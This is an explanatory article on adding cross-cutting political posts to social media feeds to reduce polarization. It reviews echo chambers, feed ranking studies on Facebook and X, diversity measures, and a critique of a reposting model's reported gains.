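# Adding Diverse Content to Social Media Feeds to Reduce Polarization

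## Newsfeeds, echo chambers and two kinds of polarization

Adding diverse content to social media feeds is a proposed remedy for political polarization. A platform such as Facebook or X would insert posts from outside a user's political camp into that user's feed. Proponents hope that people who regularly see opposing views will hold less extreme opinions, or at least dislike their opponents less. Between 2001 and 2011, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the activist Eli Pariser popularized the underlying worry that people online mostly see views they already share. Computer scientists have since developed methods that a platform could use to diversify feeds. For example, Vendeville, Giovanidis and colleagues (2022), in *Opening up echo chambers via optimal content recommendation*, calculated what kinds of posts to insert into which users' feeds, and how often, to add as much diversity as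 possible with few insertions.

### How a feed is put together

A feed, or newsfeed, is the stream of posts a platform shows a user. Some posts come from the user's friends and groups, and from people and pages the user follows. Others are suggestions from accounts the user does not follow. A program called a ranking algorithm decides which posts appear and in what order.

Facebook uses separate systems for posts from accounts the user has chosen and for suggested posts. According to Meta's public description as of June 2026, *Facebook Feed AI system*, the first system collects every eligible post from the user's friends, pages and groups, and a lightweight model narrows these to about 500. Further models predict how the user will respond to each post, for example by scrolling past it or clicking through to an outside website. The system then gives each post a relevance score and puts the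 highest-scoring posts at the top. It also avoids showing several posts of the same format, such as videos, in a row. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a similar procedure for suggested posts, which starts with some of the platform's public posts and relies on what the user has followed, liked or engaged with before.

The ranking system can introduce a political slant even if no one labels posts as left or right. One signal Meta lists is how often in the past week the user scrolled quickly past posts by the same friend. If a user keeps skipping a conservative uncle's posts, the system predicts a higher chance that they will skip the next one and ranks it lower in the feed.

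Facebook already fills more than a third of the American feed with posts from accounts the user never chose. According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), suggested posts supplied 36.6% of feed views in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, excluding advertisements. Friends, groups and followed accounts supplied 49.6%, and the remaining 13.8% came from minor products such as events and from logging errors. A diversity policy would only change how Facebook picks the suggested posts.

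X mixes posts from followed and unfollowed accounts more thoroughly. Its documentation describes one model that ranks both together in the "For You" feed (X, 2026). The company published the feed's code in January 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Facebook users who want neither ranking nor suggestions can open a separate tab that shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order.

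### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

An echo chamber is a situation in which most of what a person sees comes from people who share that person's views, whatever the cause. A filter bubble is a one-sided selection produced by a personalizing algorithm rather than by the user's own choice of whom to follow. Writers often treat the two as synonyms, and *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which surveys 129 studies, uses "echo chamber" for both. The difference matters when trying to repair a feed, because switching off personalization won't diversify the feed of a user whose followed accounts all agree with one another.

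The French Twitter data that Vendeville and colleagues used give an example of an echo chamber without a filter bubble. They took 8,277 accounts that discussed the 2017 presidential election and worked out what each would see if its feed held only posts from followed accounts, with no ranking at all. On average 73% of the posts came from supporters of the user's own party. No algorithm had filtered anything in that calculation; people had simply followed their own side. (Twitter's account suggestions may of course have helped them do so.)

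The same thing happens in simulation. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a toy platform on which language models simulated 500 users, with profiles drawn from an American election survey. Each user saw five posts from followed accounts and five popular posts from strangers, the latter chosen without regard to the user's tastes. About 92% of follower ties still ended up within one political group. Such results can depend on settings that have no obviously right value. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports an echo-chamber simulation in which lengthening the list of recommended posts from five to ten raised the weighted share of same-side interaction from 54.2% to 56.8%.

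Pariser's best-known story is an example of a filter bubble without an echo chamber. In a 2011 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Eli Pariser on “The Filter Bubble”*, he described asking two friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the uprising there. One got pages about the protests, while the other got travel pages and nothing about the protests in the top ten results. An algorithm had narrowed what the second friend saw, but the travel pages did not echo anyone's opinions.

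Pariser's other story is about Facebook. Pariser, who is on the left, had deliberately befriended conservatives there, but one morning found that they had disappeared from the feed. By Pariser's account, Facebook's software had registered more clicks on progressive links and dropped the conservatives. Personalization had created an echo chamber even though Pariser had tried to avoid one by choosing a mixed circle of friends. These anecdotes from one person show that this can happen, but not that it is common.

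Some social scientists use "echo chamber" in a stricter sense. The Reuters Institute literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* adopts a definition under which the enclosed space must both amplify a message and shield people from rebuttal, across everything they read and watch. By that definition, someone with a wholly left-wing Twitter feed who also watches the BBC is not in an echo chamber, and data from a single platform cannot prove that anyone is. The proposal to diversify feeds concerns the looser sense, since the feed is the only part of a person's media diet that the platform controls.

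### Extreme opinions and hostile feelings

"Polarization" is also ambiguous, and a change to the feed could affect one meaning of it without the other. Ideological extremity is how far a person's policy views lie from the midpoint of the scale. Affective polarization is the gap between a person's warmth toward their own party and toward the opposing party. Political scientists had long argued about whether ordinary Americans' policy views were moving apart when Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, in *Affect, Not Ideology*, proposed looking at the social distance between partisans instead. Iyengar et al. (2019) argue that this distance comes from identity, since people tend to like their own group and dislike the other once they think of themselves as Democrats or Republicans.

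A Democrat might want taxes left about where they are, some limits on abortion and somewhat firmer border control, yet be appalled if a daughter married a Republican. This voter is near the middle of any policy scale but strongly polarized in feeling. Mason (2015) describes an American electorate much like this, which may agree on many things and still cannot get along. A libertarian Republican, by contrast, might want to abolish the income tax and close the public schools, yet be happily married to a Democrat and regard Democrats as decent people with a poor grasp of economics. This voter's policy views are extreme, but they come with hardly any hostility toward the other party.

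Researchers usually measure this hostility with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. The Democrat above might give Democrats 80 degrees and Republicans 10, a gap of 70, while the libertarian might give Republicans 70 and Democrats 60, a gap of 10. In American surveys, the average rating of the other party fell from 48 degrees in the 1970s to about 20 by 2020.

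The instrument is imprecise. The political scientist Fiorina, who doubts that partisan hatred is as bad as the literature suggests, quotes the wording from the main American election survey, which begins by asking about "political leaders and other people who are in the news". A respondent thinking of senators may well give a lower rating than one thinking of the neighbours.

Studies use different scales, so experimenters often report results in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, and is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Suppose the thermometer gap has a standard deviation of 30 degrees among people with an ordinary feed, and a new feed narrows the average gap by 3 degrees. The effect is 3/30, or 0.1 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person with the new feed is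 less polarized than about 54% of people with the ordinary feed, compared with 50% if the new feed had no effect. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations would raise that to 69%. The same 3 degrees would count as 0.2 standard deviations in a sample whose answers varied half as much, so it helps to know the raw change as well.

### From warning to proposal

Before social media, Sunstein (2001) argued in *Democracy and the Internet* that the "Daily Me", a news package that readers design entirely for themselves, removes two things a democracy needs. People should encounter topics and opinions they did not choose, as they do when leafing through a newspaper or walking past a protest, and most citizens should have some experiences in common.

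Sunstein's fear about extremism rested on group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to move further in the direction they already lean when they talk among themselves. The two standard explanations are that members hear many arguments for their side and few against it, and that they shift toward whatever view seems to dominate because they want the others to think well of them.

In an article on Facebook's website, Sunstein (2018) described an experiment he and colleagues ran in Colorado. They brought together about sixty people, in groups of around six, from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty for fifteen minutes, and members privately wrote down their views before and after. In almost every group, members' views became more extreme and more alike. Sunstein thought that social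 media was constantly repeating the experiment, and urged Facebook to change its News Feed to counter fragmentation.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. It had no mixed groups, so it could not show whether contact with the other side makes people more moderate. It also measured positions on issues, not feelings about opponents. Its subjects talked face to face, whereas people using a feed spend much of their time reading.

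Sunstein wrote in 2001 about readers who did their own filtering. Ten years later, Pariser complained that software now did it for them, invisibly, and that a company that wants clicks has no reason to show people anything that makes them uncomfortable. He wanted ranking algorithms to consider more than what users are likely to click, and suggested an "important" button beside Facebook's "like". Neither writer worked out how many opposing posts a feed should contain. Researchers took up that question in later, more technical work, where they also had to decide exactly what the platform should do.

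### Ways to diversify a feed

The most direct method is to insert posts. Vendeville and colleagues treat this as if every user followed one extra account, run by the platform, that posts straight into their feed. Posts that the platform inserts to change the political mix are curated recommendations, and their share of all arriving posts is the budget, B. With B = 0.02, one arriving post in fifty is curated. Users can repost the inserted posts, which may then reach people whose feeds the platform did not alter.

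A platform can also keep the number of posts fixed and replace a like-minded post (one from the user's own political side) with a cross-cutting one (from the opposing side). Larooij and Törnberg tested a version of this on their toy platform. They left the five posts from followed accounts alone and gave extra weight to political opponents when filling the other five places. In practice, inserting and replacing differ little, because a person who reads forty posts a day and finds two new ones near the top will probably miss two further down.

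Reordering changes only the sequence of posts. Most large platforms already do some of it for variety, for example to avoid showing several posts in a row by one author. But *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) points out that reordering cannot help if the posts gathered at the start were all alike. The French users who followed only their own party would have no posts from the other side to move up.

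Demoting like-minded sources means lowering their scores so that their posts appear further down the feed or not at all. Users then see less content they agree with, but this doesn't guarantee that they see more opposing views, because posts about unrelated topics such as recipes or football may fill the space.

Finally, a platform can suggest accounts to follow. The user has to accept the suggestion, but a new follow then lasts until the user undoes it, whereas inserted content appears only as long as the platform keeps adding it. Suggestions are usually based on shared opinions or shared acquaintances, and Vendeville and colleagues cite several studies in which linking people in these ways encouraged echo chambers. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) compares both rules with random suggestions in a simulation. Other researchers have looked for cross-party suggestions that users are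 likely to accept.

### The argument in five premises

The case for any of these measures as a remedy for polarization needs all of the following to be true:

1. Feeds are one-sided.
2. A small share of curated posts makes them much more diverse.
3. More diverse exposure moderates people's opinions or their feelings.
4. Users and platforms can bear the cost.
5. The gain survives when the platform applies the policy to everyone, and the platform may legitimately do so.

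Researchers can check the first two claims by counting and modelling posts. The third is about people, and it could be false even if every feed became perfectly balanced. It also combines a claim about policy views with a claim about feelings. The moderate Democrat with hostile feelings has little room to become more moderate on policy, but could give much warmer ratings on the feeling thermometer.

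According to the Integrity Institute's *Information Diversification*, platforms have seldom tried such measures because they go against users' preferences and therefore against the market. The fifth premise is partly empirical and partly moral. Empirically, an experiment changes the feeds of some volunteers and leaves the rest of the platform as it was, whereas a general policy would also change what everyone else reposts and what authors find worth writing. Morally, a company that sets the political mix of millions of feeds has a power that many people would rather it did not have, even if the mix is a good one.

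People can favour diverse feeds for reasons other than reducing polarization. Someone who mainly values Sunstein's unplanned encounters because they inform citizens about what others think could give up the third premise and still favour the policy.

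## How one-sided feeds are and how diversity is measured

Whether feeds are one-sided depends partly on the measure. The simplest measure is the share of posts in a feed that come from the user's own political side, which Vendeville and colleagues call *echo*. If an Emmanuel Macron supporter's feed has 73 posts from fellow Macron supporters and 27 from supporters of other parties, the user's echo is 0.73.

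### Echo and the diversity index

Echo takes no account of how the other 27 posts are spread. They could all come from one neighbouring party, or from four different ones. Vendeville and colleagues therefore also calculate a diversity index, written Φ (the Greek letter phi):

Φ = S/(S−1) · Σ p(1−p)

S is the number of parties, p is the share of the feed that supports a particular party, and Σ means adding up p(1−p) over all the parties. This sum is the probability that two posts drawn at random from the feed support different parties (if the first goes back before the second draw). It is 0 when every post supports the same party and highest when all parties have equal shares, at 1/2 for two parties and 4/5 for five. Multiplying by S/(S−1) makes the maximum 1 however many parties there are.

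With two parties, the multiplier is 2, so a feed split 80/20 scores 2 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.64. The table gives scores for other splits, along with their entropy (−Σ p log₂ p), a measure from information theory that researchers often use for the same purpose.

| Split of the feed | Φ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 80/20 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 60/40 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
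| 50/50 | 1 | 1 |

On either measure, the first few opposing posts have the largest effect. Going from a 100/0 split to 90/10 adds 0.36 to Φ, while going from 60/40 to 50/50 adds only 0.04. Because of the shape of the formula, a platform with very one-sided feeds can report a large rise in Φ after a small change to them.

With two parties, Φ and entropy always rank feeds in the same order, but with more parties their rankings can differ. Suppose there are five parties. One feed is split evenly between two of them, and another is 70% from one party and 7.5% from each of the other four. Φ is slightly higher for the first feed (0.63 against 0.61), but entropy is much higher for the second (1.48 against 1.00), because entropy increases more when a feed includes small amounts from parties that would otherwise be missing. Vendeville and colleagues chose Φ because p appears in it only as a square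 or lower power, which makes it much faster for a computer to find the best posts to insert.

Neither index depends on which side the user is on or how far apart the parties are. A Democrat who sees only Republican posts has a Φ of 0, and so does a Democrat who sees only Democratic posts, although their echoes are 0 and 1 respectively. A far-left French voter gets the same Φ from a feed split equally between the far left and the moderate left as from one split equally between the far left and the far right.

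A more general measure could deal with the second problem. Bengani and colleagues describe "intra-list diversity", the average dissimilarity between pairs of items in a list. If posts from different parties have a dissimilarity of 1 and posts from the same party 0, averaging over random pairs gives the sum in Φ. A platform could instead give a far-left and far-right pair a higher dissimilarity than a far-left and centre-left pair, but someone would have to decide how far apart the parties are.

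### Labelling posts by source or by content

All these measures require a political label for each post, which most researchers take from the source. In the French data, experts had assigned accounts to parties by hand, and Vendeville and colleagues gave each tweet the party of whoever first wrote it. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. If a Macron supporter retweets a Le Pen supporter to mock them, the tweet counts as far-right content in the feeds of the Macron supporter's followers.

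The largest study of American feeds, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), also labels content by source. It used Facebook's own software to score each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A page's score is the average score of the people who follow it or share its posts. Sources at 0.4 or below count as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and the rest as neither. By this method, the fan page of a football club in a conservative town could count as a conservative source, and its match reports as like-minded content for a conservative fan. Nyhan and colleagues argue for including such posts because even posts that aren't explicitly political can carry cues about political identity, but they say that measuring the slant of the posts themselves would be a valuable next step.

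Labelling by post avoids this problem but takes more work. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* uses a halfway method, scoring a tweet by the known bias of the website it links to, or by its hashtags. This method can't score a post that has neither. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users to judge the political leaning of individual tweets from their own feeds, and had the language model GPT-4 judge the same tweets. Readers can misjudge an author they dislike, and GPT-4 saw the text but not the images. It is some reassurance that the two sets of labels gave broadly similar results.

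### Measured feeds in France and the United States

The average echo among the 8,277 French Twitter users was 0.73, but it varied widely. Averages by party ranged from 0.53 for supporters of the Socialist Party to 0.80 for supporters of the far-left France Insoumise. About 30% of users had an echo above 0.9, and about 5% had an echo of exactly 1, meaning they saw no posts from supporters of any other party. The average Φ was 0.38.

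These figures cover committed partisans and partisan posts. Vendeville and colleagues began with 22,853 accounts that had discussed the election, then removed those that had no known party, were inactive, or, in some cases, were poorly connected to the rest. They reconstructed each feed as if it held one post at a time, replaced by the next tweet or retweet from a followed account, and measured the share of time each party's posts spent there. Most tweets came from authors of unknown affiliation, and they excluded the time those tweets spent in the feed. Someone who followed mostly comedians, along with a few Socialists, could therefore have an echo of 1.

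Nyhan and colleagues had far better data. They could see what Facebook had actually shown to all of its active adult users in the United States, of whom there were 231 million a month, between late June and late September 2020. The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones, with the rest from sources that were neither. Extreme cases were less common than in France:

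| Share of posts from like-minded sources | Share of US Facebook users |
|---|---|
| Over 75% | 20.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| Under 25% | 23.1% |

Opposing views were still scarce. Only 32.2% of users got at least a quarter of their posts from cross-cutting sources. People who used Facebook every day had about the same mix as everyone else.

The American feeds look much more mixed than the French ones mostly because the American calculation includes neutral sources in the total, while the French one leaves out posts from people with no known party. Without the neutral sources, the American own-side share is roughly 50.4 / (50.4 + 14.7), or 77%, though the two medians need not belong to the same user. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021), a field experiment on Facebook news, found a similar imbalance in a smaller sample of American users from 2018.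 In the feeds of people who had received no intervention, the opposing side's share of partisan news was 33 percentage points short of half, or about 17%.

So the first premise holds for the partisan part of the feed. Most of what a typical user sees from identifiable partisans comes from the user's own side, although only a minority of users see almost nothing else. The premise is much weaker for the feed as a whole, because most of it isn't political. In Nyhan and colleagues' data, the median user's feed was 6.9% political content and 6.7% news. Participants with unaltered feeds in the same team's experiment saw an average of 267 posts a day. At that rate, about 18 posts would be political, and completely rebalancing them would leave about 250 others unchanged.

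It is also unclear what a feed should be compared with. An even split is a natural benchmark for an index, but few people read evenly split news anywhere. Levy found that the news sites Americans reached through Facebook were more politically segregated than the ones they reached in other ways, which suggests that Facebook makes the news people see more one-sided. But the review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* cites evidence that echo chambers are smaller online than offline. A feed that is 20% cross-cutting is far from an even split but may still show the user more disagreement than they encounter offline. Bengani and colleagues conclude that researchers have no agreed baseline, and ask readers who dislike the published numbers what the numbers should be.

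### What users choose and what ranking adds

The French feeds were one-sided even without any ranking because users mostly followed accounts that supported their own party (62% to 88% of the accounts they followed, depending on the party), and those accounts mostly shared posts from their own side. About 89% of retweets in the data were between supporters of the same party. Experiments with automated accounts suggest that the first account a user follows also matters. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, bots that first followed a right-leaning source stayed on the conservative side, while those that first followed a left-leaning source drifted toward the centre.

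Ranking's contribution to this is harder to determine. In a 2015 study of Facebook data, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic concluded that individual choices limited people's exposure to opposing news from friends more than ranking did. But Levy points out that the study did not experimentally vary what people followed. Conservatives who choose to follow MSNBC are unusual. They may click on its posts often, which leads Facebook to keep showing them those posts. Their feeds are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to an ordinary conservative who followed the same page.

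Levy avoided this problem by randomly assigning American Facebook users in early 2018 to receive an invitation to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, an invitation to subscribe to up to four conservative ones, or no invitation. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one outlet. A browser extension recorded which posts appeared in some participants' feeds. The number of posts a person sees from an outlet is the product of whether they subscribe, the share of their feed Facebook gives the outlet once they do, and the total number of posts they look at.

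An example with invented numbers shows how this separates choice from ranking. Suppose people who are offered like-minded outlets subscribe to 2 of them on average, each outlet supplies 1.5% of the feed, and each person sees 1,000 posts, so 30 posts come from the new outlets. People who are offered opposing outlets subscribe to 1.5 on average, and each outlet supplies 1% of 950 posts, for a total of about 14. The gap is 16 posts. If Facebook had also given each opposing outlet 1.5% of the feed, with nothing else changed, people would have seen about 7 more posts from them, which is the part of the gap due to ranking. If people had subscribed to 2 opposing outlets instead of 1.5, they would have seen about 5 more, which is the part due to choice. The rest comes from differences in total use and from the way the three factors multiply one another.

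In Levy's data, the largest part of the gap came from ranking. People were also less willing to subscribe to opposing outlets, but even when they did, Facebook showed them fewer of those outlets' posts. *The Facebook filter bubble* (American Economic Association, 2021) gives the example of two liberals, one subscribed to MSNBC and the other to Fox News. The first sees more posts from MSNBC than the second sees from Fox.

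Levy stresses that this doesn't mean Facebook ranked posts by their politics, since signals such as past engagement can have the same result. The effect grew slightly over time, as expected if the system was responding to people's clicks. Levy also found no sign that Facebook selected posts from a given outlet to match users' politics, showing liberals the more liberal ones and conservatives the more conservative ones.

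Levy found that among people who received no invitation, the feed was no more one-sided than the list of outlets they had subscribed to, which seems at first to contradict the study's other results. Levy's explanation is that few people follow an opposing outlet unless they are especially interested in it, so the ranking system is unlikely to hide its posts. The filtering mainly affects subscriptions that people take up after a nudge, which are the kind a diversity policy would create. A platform that suggests opposing accounts would probably also have to adjust its ranking, or users who followed those accounts would seldom see their posts.

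Evidence of similar filtering on Twitter is weaker. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that ranking raised the visibility of far-left accounts by 21.8% for the far-left users who followed them, and that the boost was smaller for accounts politically further from the user. The 21.8% estimate is based on only 51 users, and its margin of error runs from 5% to 43%. The estimated effect for right-leaning accounts was an 11% reduction, which could easily be due to chance.

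### Diverse feeds full of attacks

Φ depends only on whose posts appear in a feed, so a hostile feed can score higher than a civil one. Suppose half the posts in a Democrat's feed are by Democrats who call Republicans fascists, and half are by Republicans who call Democrats traitors. The echo is 0.5 and Φ is 1, the best possible score. Another Democrat sees 80 posts from friendly Democrats and 20 from Republicans who calmly explain why they want lower taxes. That feed scores only 0.64, although it seems much more likely to reduce hostility between the parties.

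Ranking for engagement can push real feeds somewhat toward the first kind. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the top ten tweets Twitter's algorithm selected for each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated every tweet without being told which list it came from. The algorithm's selection expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and contained more hostility toward political opponents. Users said they felt worse about the other side after reading it. They also liked the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological list.

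Milli and colleagues then re-sorted the same tweets by how much users said they wanted to see them. The new feeds were less angry and hostile, almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Each user's pool held only about twenty tweets, and much of what users wanted to avoid came from the other side, so re-sorting made the feeds more one-sided. Users might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

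*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) measured whether posts match what users say they value. It did not measure anger, but it received wide coverage as proof that X shows its users posts that make them angry. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) is typical of the headlines, and Stanford University titled its announcement *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026).

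The researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the protection of nature. In September and October 2024 they collected posts from the accounts each person followed, used a language model to detect which values the posts expressed, and checked which posts the "For You" algorithm favoured. They then compared each user's values with those in the posts by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Users tended somewhat to follow accounts whose posts expressed the values they cared about (a correlation of 0.30), but the algorithm slightly favoured values they cared about less (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

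Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies matched less well, and for Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a Democrat keeps arguing with posts about law and order, the system will supply more of them. This explanation is plausible but far from proven. The analysis of individual engagement used 961 actions, perhaps 65 of them replies, by 149 people, and the researchers call for a causal test. Stanford University went further than the paper when it announced that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which was not true of likes or reposts.

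The paper gives no figure for how much of the promoted content was cross-cutting, and readers cannot work it out from the mismatch in values. The algorithm favoured posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and public security, and held back posts about caring and concern for others. Conservatives write many of the favoured posts, but a Democratic mayor worried about crime might write them too. The comparison covered only posts from accounts that users followed, so a Democrat who follows only other Democrats could still have a badly mismatched feed, with an echo of 1.

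If replies do have this effect, that may help explain why Facebook seemed to hide opposing outlets while X promoted posts at odds with users' values. Ranking posts mostly by clicks and likes tends to drop sources that a user ignores, while giving replies great weight tends to keep sources that the user argues with. A platform required to raise Φ could then do so by promoting posts that start arguments.

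X may already have changed this. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, agreed with the study that angry replies had been the largest source of ragebait. He said X has since given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no figures on how the share of posts from the other side changed.

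## How much curated content to insert: a model of content flow

Inserting one curated post in every fifty changes a feed very little by itself. If 73% of the partisan posts in a feed come from the user's own side and the platform gives 2% of the space to posts from the other side, the own-side share falls to about 72%. The case for inserting so few posts depends on reposting, which could let a few insertions change many feeds.

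Vendeville and colleagues modelled this process on the French Twitter data and calculated that a 2% budget would double the average diversity of the feeds. This result would support the second premise of the argument, that a small share of curated posts makes feeds much more diverse, but most of the reported increase probably comes from an unrealistic assumption about what people repost.

### How posts move from feed to feed

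*Performance Analysis of Online Social Platforms* (Giovanidis, Baynat and Vendeville, 2019) introduced the underlying model to measure how much influence each user has on a platform. Users in the model write new posts at an average rate λ (lambda) and repost randomly chosen items from their own feeds at an average rate μ (mu). Everything they write or repost immediately appears in their followers' feeds. Feeds have a fixed length, so each arriving post replaces a randomly chosen older one.

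Vendeville and colleagues added politics by labelling each post with the party it supports. Suppose Claire follows two people. Karim, who supports Macron, writes 4 posts a day and reposts 2. Denise, who supports Le Pen, writes 1 and reposts 3. Ten posts a day therefore reach Claire. If half the posts in Karim's feed are pro-Macron, and a fifth of those in Denise's, then the average number of pro-Macron posts reaching Claire each day is

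4 + (2 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.2) = 5.6

Claire's feed settles at 56% pro-Macron because a random eviction is more likely to remove a pro-Macron post when the feed has more of them. Below 56%, more pro-Macron posts come in than go out, so the share rises, and above 56% the reverse happens.

The general version is called a balance equation. For user n and party s,

pₛ(n) · Σ [λ(k) + μ(k)] = Σ [λₛ(k) + μ(k) · pₛ(k)]

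Both sums run over the accounts k that user n follows. The left side is the rate at which posts supporting party s leave the feed, which equals their share of the feed, pₛ(n), times the rate at which all posts arrive. The right side is the rate at which posts supporting s arrive, where λₛ(k) is the rate at which account k writes such posts and μ(k) · pₛ(k) is the rate at which k reposts them.

Claire's feed depends on Karim's, which depends on the feeds of the people Karim follows, and so on, possibly back to Claire. A computer therefore has to solve the equations for all users together. It starts with a guess and repeatedly recalculates every feed from the others until the numbers stop changing. The equations have only one solution as long as someone writes posts and a chain of follows leads from every user to every other.

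The equation doesn't include the length of the feed. Posts stay longer in a longer feed, but this is equally true of every party's posts, so each party's share of the feed doesn't change. Vendeville and colleagues could therefore measure the French feeds as if each held a single post.

Real feeds usually push out the oldest post, not a random one. Giovanidis and colleagues used simulations to test their assumptions about timing, selection and eviction, and found that the assumptions made very little difference to the results. But Vendeville and colleagues also knew that people prefer to repost their own political side, and left this out because it made the mathematics difficult.

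### The platform as an extra followed account

The extra account that the platform runs for each user inserts posts supporting party s into user n's feed at a rate xₛ(n). Every user gets the same budget B as a share of arriving posts, so someone with a busy feed receives more curated posts than someone with a quiet one. If followed accounts supply 98 posts a day and B is 0.02, the platform adds 2, which makes 2 out of 100. In general,

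Σ xₛ(n) = B/(1−B) · Σ [λ(k) + μ(k)]

where the sum on the left runs over parties. With the extra account included, the balance equation simplifies to

share of party s in the feed = (1−B) × (its share of posts from followed accounts) + B × (its share of curated posts)

The platform then looks for the insertion rates that maximize the average Φ across all users. The rates must satisfy the balance equation for every user and party, stay within each user's budget, and not be negative. This is a quadratic program with linear constraints, because Φ contains squares of the shares while the constraints contain no powers or products of the unknowns. Φ also has a single peak, so the software can't get stuck on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. For 8,277 users and five parties, the program has 82,770 unknowns and 49,662 constraints, and Vendeville and colleagues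 solved it in under ten minutes.

The solution takes reposting into account. For example, a user whose own feed is already balanced might still receive Socialist posts if many of their followers see hardly any.

### The reported gains

With a budget of 2%, average Φ rose from 0.38 to 0.77 and average echo fell from 0.73 to 0.50. As the budget grows, Φ approaches 1 and echo approaches 0.2, the value at which all five parties have equal shares. Each extra unit of budget improves both measures by less than the one before.

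Vendeville and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody reposted the curated posts, and the average feed improved far less. The difference follows from the formula for Φ. With five parties, Φ equals 1.25 times (1 − Σp²), where Σp² is the sum of the squared party shares. Giving 2% of a feed to new posts can shrink that sum by at most 4%, which would raise an average Φ of 0.38 to about 0.41 at best. So more than nine tenths of the reported rise must come from something other than the direct effect of the inserted posts.

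### A two-party example

A small example, with invented numbers that do not come from the paper, shows what reposting contributes. Suppose two parties are of equal size. Each person writes one post a day for their own side and reposts one item a day, so λ = μ = 1. Of the accounts each person follows, 90% are on their own side.

Let p be the own-side share of a typical feed. An own-side account sends its followers one own-side original plus a repost that is own-side with probability p. An account from the other side sends one opposing original plus a repost that supports the follower's side with probability 1 − p, since that account's own feed leans the other way. Two posts arrive from each account, so

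2p = 0.9 × (1 + p) + 0.1 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 0.833. Although 90% of followed accounts are own-side, random reposting brings in enough posts from the other side to lower the own-side share of the feed by nearly 7 points before the platform inserts any curated content.

Now let the platform fill 10% of every feed with opposing posts. Posts from followed accounts make up the other 90%, so

p = 0.9 × [0.9 × (1 + p) + 0.1 × (1 − p)] / 2

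and p falls to 0.703. If nobody reposted the curated posts, it would fall only to 0.9 × 0.833 = 0.75. Reposting therefore makes the policy more than half as effective again, with a drop of 13 points instead of 8. A 50/50 feed requires a budget of 28.6% with reposting and 40% without it.

Returns diminish here too. The first 10% of budget raises Φ from 0.56 to 0.83, the next 10% raises it to 0.97, and increasing the budget to 28.6% adds the last 0.03. This is mostly due to the shape of Φ, since the own-side share falls almost as much with the second 10% as with the first.

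If people repost only posts from their own side, each account sends only posts from its side. The own-side share starts at 0.90, and a 10% budget lowers it to 0.81, which is just the direct effect. Reposting no longer adds to the reduction, because users who see the curated posts never pass them on.

Real users are somewhere in between. In the French data, own-party posts outnumbered others in the average feed by about 2.7 to 1 (73% to 27%), but retweets within a party outnumbered retweets across parties by about 8 to 1 (89% to 11%). As a rough estimate, users were three times as likely to retweet an own-party post in their feed as one from another party. The table adds this case to the other two.

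| What users repost | Own-side share, no insertion | With 10% opposing posts | With 10%, if nobody reposts them | Budget for a 50/50 feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any post, at random | 0.833 | 0.703 | 0.750 | 28.6% |
| Own side three times as readily | 0.883 | 0.779 | 0.795 | 37.5% |
| Own side only | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 44.4% |

With a threefold preference, reposting adds less than 2 points to the effect of a 10% budget, compared with almost 5 points when reposting is random.

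### Why the headline result is too good

Random reposting made the feeds in the example more mixed before any insertion, and it did the same in the French model. Vendeville and colleagues found that the model gave an average echo of 0.55, while the measured feeds averaged 0.73. They acknowledge that the model is too moderate and attribute this to the assumption of random reposting. But the improvement they report for a 2% budget compares the measured feeds before insertion with the model's feeds after it. The caption to their results confirms that the "initial" values are estimates from the data.

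| French feeds | Average echo |
|---|---|
| Measured | 0.73 |
| Model, no curated posts | 0.55 |
| Model, 2% curated posts | 0.50 |

So 18 points of the supposed 23-point fall in echo occur before the platform inserts any posts. The curated posts account for the other 5.

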